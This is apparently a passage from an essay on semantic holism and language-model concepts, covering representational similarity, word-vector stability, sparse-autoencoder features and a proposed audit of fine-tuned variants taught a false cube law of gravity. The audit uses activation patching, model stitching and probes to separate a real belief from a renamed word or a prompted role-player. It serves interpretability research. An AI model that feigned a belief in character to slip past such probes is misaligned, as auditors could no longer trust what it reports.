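The quarter turn changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine the same. Moving *wolf* changes its cosines with the other two vectors but not their cosine with each other. In a model with 1,000 concepts, moving one would change its relations to the other 999, but each of those would keep 998 of its own 999 relations. A strict holist would say that all 1,000 concepts had changed, but measured by similarity, one has changed a lot and the others very little.

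The number of dimensions doesn't matter either. A model that represents *dog* as (0, 0, 1), *wolf* as (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *forest* as (1, 0, 0) uses three dimensions but has the same three cosines as the original.

In 1998, Churchland offered his own account of similarity between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Two years later, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared actual networks by giving two networks the same inputs, calculating the distances among the resulting activations in each, and measuring how closely the two sets of distances agreed. Networks trained on the same categorisation task developed similar arrangements of activations, even when they had different numbers of units or received the inputs in different encodings. Townsend (2023) extended the method to networks with more varied settings and used it to assess Churchland's account.

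Their procedure also avoids the circularity, because a researcher has to know that both networks received the same input, but not that they have the same concepts.

Neuroscientists adopted a similar method because they had a similar problem. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) uses tables of distances to compare brains with computational models without first working out which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron. A table of distances can also contain more information than a probe. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a linear decoder, such as a probe, shows one projection of the arrangement, while a suitably calculated table captures what any linear decoder could extract.

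Relations do not always determine which item is which. In the original arrangement, all three cosines differ, so someone who knew only the cosines and the list of words could identify each vector. But suppose *wolf* lies exactly halfway between the other two, at about (0.71, 0.71). Its cosine with each of them is then 0.71, and swapping the labels *dog* and *forest* would not change any relation.

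Large networks may have few symmetries of this kind. Rapaport cites Rudolf Carnap's example of a railway map, which shows how one might describe each object in a domain solely through its relations to the others. He also quotes the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who claimed that if someone renamed every entry in an enormous knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, people could work out the original names. But people would do this by using their knowledge of the world to match the entries to concepts they already have. Matching the original model's concepts to the gravity variant's doesn't require such inference, because the two models use the same words and the variant inherited its representations from the original.

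Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that a high similarity score can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms behind a match. For example, two systems might arrange a set of pictures in similar ways even though one relies on shape and the other on a texture that happens to go with each shape. Researchers also use many different measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says there is no settled answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

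### Two experiments with word vectors

Grindrod and colleagues studied how unstable meanings would be if they depended on relations among words. They used simple language models that assign each word one vector. In the simplest kind, a word's vector counts how often other words occur near it. In a made-up example, "dog" appears 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", so its vector is (50, 77, 3). If the vector for "cat" is (48, 4, 2) and the vector for "bird" is (0, 10, 47), the cosine similarity is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

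Grindrod and colleagues built such a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) by counting the ten words on either side of each word. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place" (just under 1,500 words) and recalculated the vectors.

Their other experiment used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from its neighbours. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words) and another on the same articles plus an online encyclopedia of philosophy (about 21 million words). The table shows the three words closest to each of four example words.

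| Word | Text added | Closest words before | Closest words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | Hemingway's story | understand, it, see | understand, it, see |
| "glass" | Hemingway's story | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table |
| "can" | Philosophy articles | could, must, will | could, must, will |
| "atomism" | Philosophy articles | hermeneutics, Marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical |

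Stein used "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway only three. All the similarities changed slightly, as the objection from instability implies they would. The similarity between "know" and "understand", for example, rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But the nine words closest to "know" stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café, and all nine of its closest words were replaced.

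Adding the philosophy articles made the second body of text about 15% larger, but the ten words closest to "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism" appeared nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the added ones. Grindrod and colleagues say its closest words changed noticeably, although seven of the ten were on both lists.

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They also cite evidence that models become more stable as their training text grows. They consider the remaining instability useful because it reveals real changes of meaning. Other researchers, for example, have used word vectors from different periods to trace how "awful" changed from "awe-inspiring" to "bad".

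These models are limited evidence about concepts. They give a word one vector for all its senses, so part of the change in "glass" comes from a switch between two senses that the word already had. Musil (2020) notes in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that word2vec's vectors also differ every time someone trains the model, because training begins from random values. Some of the differences between the two lists for "atomism" may come from this rather than from the added text.

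A more basic limitation is that word vectors do not separate meaning from belief. Musil imagines training a model on false sentences about cats, such as that they can fly or are cetaceans, and expects it to represent the word "cats" badly. But the writers of those sentences could have an ordinary concept of a cat and bizarre beliefs about cats. Word vectors can also fail to reflect a difference in belief, since "dogs are good pets" and "dogs are not good pets" contradict each other but surround "dogs" with almost the same words. The experiments show that a system of relations can absorb new text without changing everywhere, but not which changes are changes of meaning.

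Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that people's use of words may depend on what the words mean instead of determining it. The vectors would then record meaning, and their stability would not be evidence for holism.

### How similar is similar enough?

If concepts need only be similar, a critic may ask how similar they have to be. Grindrod and colleagues don't give a threshold, but they offer two replies. First, they argue that communication succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a guest tells a cook that they like peas, but dislikes the marrowfat peas the cook then serves. The two understood "peas" slightly differently, and they would never have noticed if the cook had used another kind. Second, they suggest that the threshold may have to be found by observation. Researchers could study when people complain that communication has broken down, instead of trying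 to derive a number from the model.

Both replies explain communication better than they explain contradiction. Two people can understand each other only partly and still well enough to cook dinner, but the original model and the variant either contradict each other about the cube law or they don't. It is hard to see how a cosine similarity of 0.97 between their concepts would make one of them wrong. A holist can solve this problem by appealing to reference as well as similarity. If both models refer to gravity, they contradict each other, and similarity measures how similarly they think about gravity. Reference also helps with the circularity, because two thinkers can count as making the same inference when their premises and conclusions are about the same things.

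An overall score can also hide the relation that matters most. A variant that used "gravity" for the tidal force would have a different concept, but it might still represent the word close to "Moon", "mass", "force" and "planet", so most of the word's nearest neighbours would stay the same. A variant that gave up many beliefs about gravity might keep the concept and yet have a lower score, so no threshold on the score alone would classify both variants correctly.

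Appealing to similar concepts works better for related models than for people in general. Someone who has never been to Omaha may share few beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, so if all those beliefs count toward the meaning of "Omaha", it is doubtful that the two have similar concepts of it. A model and its variants shared every belief before their further training, and modest training leaves most of those beliefs unchanged.

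### Are features the atoms of meaning?

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer an alternative to holism. If an activation is a sum of separate features, a word's meaning may depend on which features its activation contains rather than on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls this the feature composition view. The meaning of "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from its representation of "lion" and add *cuddly*. The view would avoid holism as long as some words were unrelated to some of the basic features, as "breakfast" presumably is to *man*.

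Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of the meaning just because an autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding them up. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would be identical, so one could use the same strips to rebuild many different words, but the strips would not be parts of what the words mean. Many features are interpretable, which is better evidence for the feature composition view but not conclusive.

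The view also faces an old problem, raised by Fodor. If the meaning of "red" consists of *colour* and something else, then the something else should be a possible meaning on its own. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to pick out a colour, which makes the *colour* part redundant. Features are also active to different degrees, and it is unclear what "king" would mean if its *royal* feature were half as active. Grindrod mentions these difficulties but does not treat them as decisive.

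The features that researchers find are a bigger problem for the view. In one small model, four features account for nearly all of the activation for "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one roughly to first-person contexts and one to verbs about the body. Grindrod chose the example because it is unusually clean, but even here the feature for "grow" carries most of the meaning. A random sample from a larger model includes features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and the phrase "working on", which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings.

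Autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, which helps explain this. An autoencoder may learn one feature for *Lily* and another for *women's names other than Lily*, and large autoencoders also learn compound features, like the one for Einstein. Newer designs called Matryoshka autoencoders push some features to be more general, but Grindrod finds little sign of basic meanings in a sample of those either.

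Grindrod therefore proposes to treat features, like words, as items in the network of relations. Features with related meanings also lie close together, which fits this proposal. But rejecting the feature composition view does not by itself establish holism. Grindrod observes that an autoencoder's list of separately labelled features most resembles atomism, the view that each item has its meaning independently of the others. If atomism is right, the distances between features might reflect their meanings without determining them.

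The remaining difficulty Grindrod sees is whether features are countable. Between any two directions in a model's activations there is always another, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, which are hard to picture as a network of separate items. He replies that most directions probably mean nothing, and that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between those for salt and air conditioning, or between the neighbouring features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. He allows that some meanings seem continuous, such as how tall a person must be to count as tall. But relations can hold among infinitely many points, as distances do on a map, so holism may not need countable features.

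## How can one tell a changed belief from a changed concept in a given case?

Suppose an auditor compares the original model with three others that all produce the sentence "Gravity weakens with the cube of distance". The *cube-law variant* is the gravity variant discussed so far. The *magnetism variant* holds ordinary beliefs about physics but uses "gravity" for magnetism and an invented word, "velm", for gravity. Its sentence is true, because a bar magnet's field weakens with the cube of distance far from the magnet. The *role-player* is the original model prompted to play a physicist who believes the cube law.

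The magnetism variant still has the concept of gravity but expresses it with another word. This is about the easiest kind of conceptual change to detect, so a test that misses it will be of little use for subtler ones.

### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. Ishmael in *Moby-Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, but he agrees with Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood, so they may differ only over how to use "fish".

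Chalmers proposes the *method of elimination* to detect such disputes. One bars the disputed word and looks for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If such a sentence exists, the dispute is not wholly verbal; otherwise, it is probably wholly verbal.

The auditor could ban the words "gravity", "gravitational" and "velm", then ask how the pull between two lead balls changes when the distance between them doubles. The original model answers that it falls to a quarter, and the cube-law variant answers an eighth, so they disagree about more than a word. The magnetism variant also answers a quarter, and it agrees with the original about bar magnets. The role-player answers an eighth in character and a quarter when the auditor tells it to stop pretending, so the auditor should ask both with and without that instruction.

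Chalmers gives a rough test of whether a disagreement over a new sentence is part of the disagreement over the old one. If reasonable parties came to agree on the new sentence, whichever way they settled it, they should then agree on the old one. An auditor could put the same answer about the lead balls in both models' prompts and ask about gravity again. The result would need careful interpretation, because models readily accept authoritative text.

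The method can fail if training has also changed the meanings of the remaining words, such as "pull". Chalmers recommends repeating it with those words barred as well. Repeating it may eventually leave no words for stating the disagreement. For example, if a language had only one moral word, "good", barring it could make a real moral dispute impossible to express. Chalmers thinks this happens only with especially primitive concepts, whereas gravity can be described in many other ways.

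A verbal dispute also doesn't prove that the parties have different concepts. Chalmers adapts William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side. Two people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and both use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it, so they have the same concept and one of them is wrong about the word. The magnetism variant could also have the ordinary concept and be wrong about the word, if it defers to ordinary speakers. The auditor could tell it that physicists use "gravity" for what makes apples fall and see whether it accepts the correction, as Burge's patient did, or replies that it meant something else.

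Chalmers's *subscript gambit* is quicker when the auditor already suspects that a word has two meanings. The auditor defines "gravity₁" as the pull between any two masses and "gravity₂" as magnetism, then asks each model about both. The cube-law variant should disagree with the original model about gravity₁, while the magnetism variant should agree with the original about both.

### Asking what the word picks out

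One can also test what "gravity" refers to by describing what a force does and asking each model to name it. If asked what keeps Saturn's moons from drifting away, the original, the cube-law variant and the role-player should answer "gravity", and the magnetism variant should answer "velm". If asked what holds a note to a refrigerator door, the magnetism variant should answer "gravity".

The description must not contain the disputed belief. The cube-law variant would not call "the force that weakens with the square of distance" gravity, even if it means the same thing by the word. Familiar examples are also risky, because the magnetism variant may repeat "the apple fell because of gravity" only because the phrase was common in its training data. The auditor should ask both for the word that fits a description and for a description that fits the word, since the model edited to place the Eiffel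 Tower in Rome gave the new answer in only one direction.

Wrong answers do not always mean that the reference has changed. A variant that thought gravity acted only on metals would describe it much as the magnetism variant does, but could still be referring to gravity and be wrong about it, as Luke was about Peano.

### Distant inferences

An auditor could adapt the indirect tasks that Slocum and colleagues used, and ask all three models to write code for a spacecraft's course or to estimate how many planets have stable orbits. The cube-law variant should apply its law to masses in every task where the law is relevant. If the magnetism variant is told that a region has "strong gravity", it should predict that compasses will be unreliable there, not that objects will weigh more.

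This test does not separate the cube-law variant from the role-player very well, because prompted models also applied false claims widely. The auditor can try to separate them by telling the role-player to stop pretending before the task, or by giving it a task where a wrong answer would do harm. Abandoning a claim when challenged is weaker evidence of pretence, because the models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also did this under pressure, though their prompts had not told them to role-play.

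A missing inference is also hard to interpret. The model may have failed to work it out, or the training documents may have ruled it out. If the documents explained why a year on Earth keeps its length despite the cube law, the variant would give the usual answer about the year and still believe the law.

### Swapping activations between models

Researchers can also move part of one model's computation into another. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced this as cross-model activation patching. The auditor could apply it to the original and the cube-law variant as follows:

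1. Choose a sentence that both models will complete, such as "When the distance doubles, gravity falls to one". The original continues with "quarter" and the variant with "eighth".
2. Run the variant on the sentence and save its activation at the token "gravity" after a chosen layer.
3. Run the original on the same sentence, but replace its activation at that token and layer with the saved one. Let the original's remaining layers finish the computation.
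4. Measure how far the original's answer has moved towards the variant's.
5. Repeat at other layers and tokens, and in the opposite direction.

The result is easiest to read as a share of the difference between the models:

share = (*p*_swapped − *p*_orig) / (*p*_variant − *p*_orig)

where each *p* is the probability of "eighth". If the original gives it 5%, the variant 85% and the original with the swapped activation 45%, the share is (45 − 5)/(85 − 5) = 50%.

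A share of 50% would show that the activation at "gravity" carries some of what makes the variant answer "eighth", but not that the concept has changed. The auditor can learn more about the concept from sentences on which the models agree. If the original's later layers can use the cube-law variant's activation at "gravity" to complete sentences about apples and orbits as usual, that activation still serves the same function as the original's. The magnetism variant's activation should instead make the original more likely to complete "Gravity pulls most strongly on objects made of" with "iron".

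Prakash and colleagues used the method on a task in which a model reads what is in each of seven boxes and then says what one of them contains. The original Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two copies fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. The researchers identified the attention heads that fetch the right object and moved their outputs from a fine-tuned copy into the original, which raised the original's accuracy to that of the copy. The original could therefore use the copy's activations without any translation, as we would expect if both models represented objects in the same way. However, the fine-tuned copies were better at the task but did not hold different beliefs from the original.

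In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how models judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock scored the answers by d′, which is 0 when a model rates true and false statements alike and negative when it rates the false ones as more true. On 100 pairs of statements, the base version of OLMo 2 scored 0.34. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, it scored 3.09. When Laubrock replaced the base model's activations at the statement's own tokens after layer 12 of 32 with those of the fine-tuned model, the base model's score rose to 2.59, closing 82% of the gap. The same swap had no effect from layer 20 onwards.

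In another model, Apertus, swapping the statement's tokens never gave a share above 23%, while swapping the tokens after it gave 96% by layer 10. So similar improvements in the two models' answers came largely from a change in how OLMo 2 represents the statement, and from a change further along in Apertus. An auditor who tested only one layer or one set of tokens could have missed either change.

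### Stitching two models together

Stitching feeds the activations from one model's lower layers into the other model's upper layers, for all tokens at once. This shows roughly how deep in the network a change lies.

In a larger sample of negated statements, the base version of OLMo 2 scored 0.63 and the fine-tuned version 3.20. With the first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the score was 3.76. With the first sixteen from the base model, it was 0.38. The improvement therefore seems to depend mostly on layers 9 to 16. Both combinations scored outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers itself affects the score. Laubrock also found this when the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a textbook summary. In that test, 10 of 36 combinations scored reliably outside the range of the two original models.

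Models with a common ancestor can usually be stitched together directly. Stitching unrelated models requires a fitted map between their activations, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a map trained to give the right outputs can make models seem more similar than they are. Such a map might convert the magnetism variant's "gravity" into the original model's and so hide the difference the auditor was looking for.

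### What a swap can miss

A model can draw on a newly learned fact at more than one position in a text. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts, such as which actors appear together in made-up films. They then used the fine-tuned weights for some tokens and the original weights for the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it. In some cases, one of the two places was enough.

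The model might likewise retrieve the cube law when it processes the word "gravity", or only when it is about to answer. The swap would transfer the law to the original model in the first case but not in the second, and neither result would show that the concept had changed. Nief and colleagues swap weights because replacing an activation overwrites everything the model has already gathered at that token. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that swapping activations locates where information takes effect, which need not be where it originates.

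The influence of a role or habit may come from text outside the question. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took three models and LoRA variants trained on twelve tasks, and swapped between them the stored information that later tokens read from earlier ones. None of the tasks was to believe a particular false fact. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the stored information, but skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not. Much of the effect came from the system prompt and the markers that separate turns in a chat. The role-player may work similarly. If so, swapping its activation at "gravity" might change very little, because its prompt would still determine the answer.

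A swap can also target the wrong part of an activation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), replacing a base model's coordinates in one plane with a fine-tuned model's raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Replacing them along a small number of directions in which the two models differed raised its accuracy to 73.0%. A swap that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that two models represent something in the same way.

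### Reading the variants with the original's tools

The auditor could train a probe on the original model to recognise when a text is about gravity. The probe should then respond to "gravity" in the cube-law variant and the role-player, but to "velm" in the magnetism variant. The training texts should include many about gravity that never use the word, or the probe may learn to recognise the word itself and respond to it in every model.

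The token at which the auditor reads the activations also matters. Laubrock studied judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a text, comparing probes across six base models and their post-trained versions. At the tokens of the text, moving a probe between versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Part of this difference may come from easy material, because many probes at the text tokens had the highest possible score, which could hide small losses. Even so, a probe for gravity seems more reliable at the word itself than at the answer.

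A truth probe also needs calibration, and its readings on the topic of the conversation can reverse when the model is playing a role. The probe should not be the only evidence used to distinguish the cube-law variant from the role-player.

### Comparing the neighbours

One can compare which representations lie near each other in each model, a check that does not depend on coordinates. In the original model, "gravity" should lie near "mass", "weight" and "orbit". The cube-law variant should keep these neighbours. In the magnetism variant, "gravity" should lie near "magnet", "iron" and "compass", and "velm" should lie where "gravity" used to. The role-player's representations may shift slightly, as they would with any change of context.

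To judge the size of a shift, the auditor needs a control, such as a variant trained on the same number of documents about cakes. Overall similarity scores can be too high. In three model families, Laubrock found similarities of 0.97 to 0.999 between the base and post-trained models' activations for the same texts, but warns that the measure is biased upwards with only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. The auditor can learn more here by comparing individual neighbours than from one score for the whole space.

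### The expected results

The table gives predictions for the three models, assuming that each is as described.

| Test | Cube-law variant | Magnetism variant | Role-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring "gravity" | Still disagrees with the original | Agrees with the original | Disagrees in character, agrees out of it |
| Naming what holds moons in orbit | "Gravity" | "Velm" | "Gravity" |
| Distant inferences from "gravity" | About masses, using the cube law | About magnets and iron | About masses, using the cube law only in character |
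| Putting its "gravity" activation into the original | Still about falling and orbits, perhaps with the cube law | Shifts towards magnets and iron | Little change |
| The original's probe for gravity | Responds to "gravity" | Responds to "velm" | Responds to "gravity" |
| Neighbours of "gravity" | "Mass", "orbit" | "Magnet", "iron" | "Mass", "orbit" |

The magnetism variant is clearly different from the others in every row. The role-player is clearly different from the cube-law variant only where the auditor also tests the role-player out of character.

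### When the tests conflict

Barring the word is the most neutral of the tests, because it takes no theory of concepts to see whether two models still disagree about lead balls. Chalmers offers it as a practical aid rather than a definition, and it shows whether a disagreement is verbal, not whether two concepts are the same.

The other tests also produce neutral observations, but we need a theory of concepts to interpret them. Someone who identifies concepts by reference will treat questions about what the word picks out as decisive, while a conceptual role theorist will give most weight to distant inferences and neighbours. An originalist needs to know whether a variant still uses what it inherited, which swaps and the original's probes can show. Those two tests also bear on conceptual role because they show what a representation does.

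If two tests conflict, the auditor should first check whether one of them is faulty. A probe that fails on the moons of Saturn as well as on the exponent has probably stopped working. A swap that fails at one layer may succeed at another. If the model's answer changes when it stops playing a role, that answer was weak evidence of belief.

Some conflicts between the tests will remain after these checks, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a variant uses "gravity" for every pull at a distance, including magnetism. It gives the usual answer about Saturn's moons, and when it can't use the word "gravity", it agrees with the original model about both apples and magnets. Yet "gravity" has moved closer to "iron". The best conclusion is that the word now expresses a broader concept, while the variant's beliefs about the world are the same.

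Suppose instead that the cube-law variant still uses "gravity" for what holds moons in orbit and still disagrees with the original when the word is barred, but the neighbours of "gravity" have shifted more than in the control. Then the two models contradict each other about gravity and also represent it somewhat differently. Whether that difference amounts to a new concept depends on one's theory of concepts, and further swaps or probes would not settle it. The auditor can still report the findings, and can decide whether to keep using an old probe by checking whether it still works.

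No published study appears to have run this set of tests on variants with opposed beliefs. Slocum and colleagues combined distant inferences with truth probes for the cube law and other falsehoods, but to measure how deeply the variants believed the claims, not whether their concepts had changed. Laubrock combined stitching, activation swaps, probe transfer and a measure of relational similarity, but compared base models with their post-trained versions, which differed in how well they made a judgement. Adding the magnetism variant to either design would be useful, because researchers would know in advance that its word had changed meaning and could see which tests detect the change.
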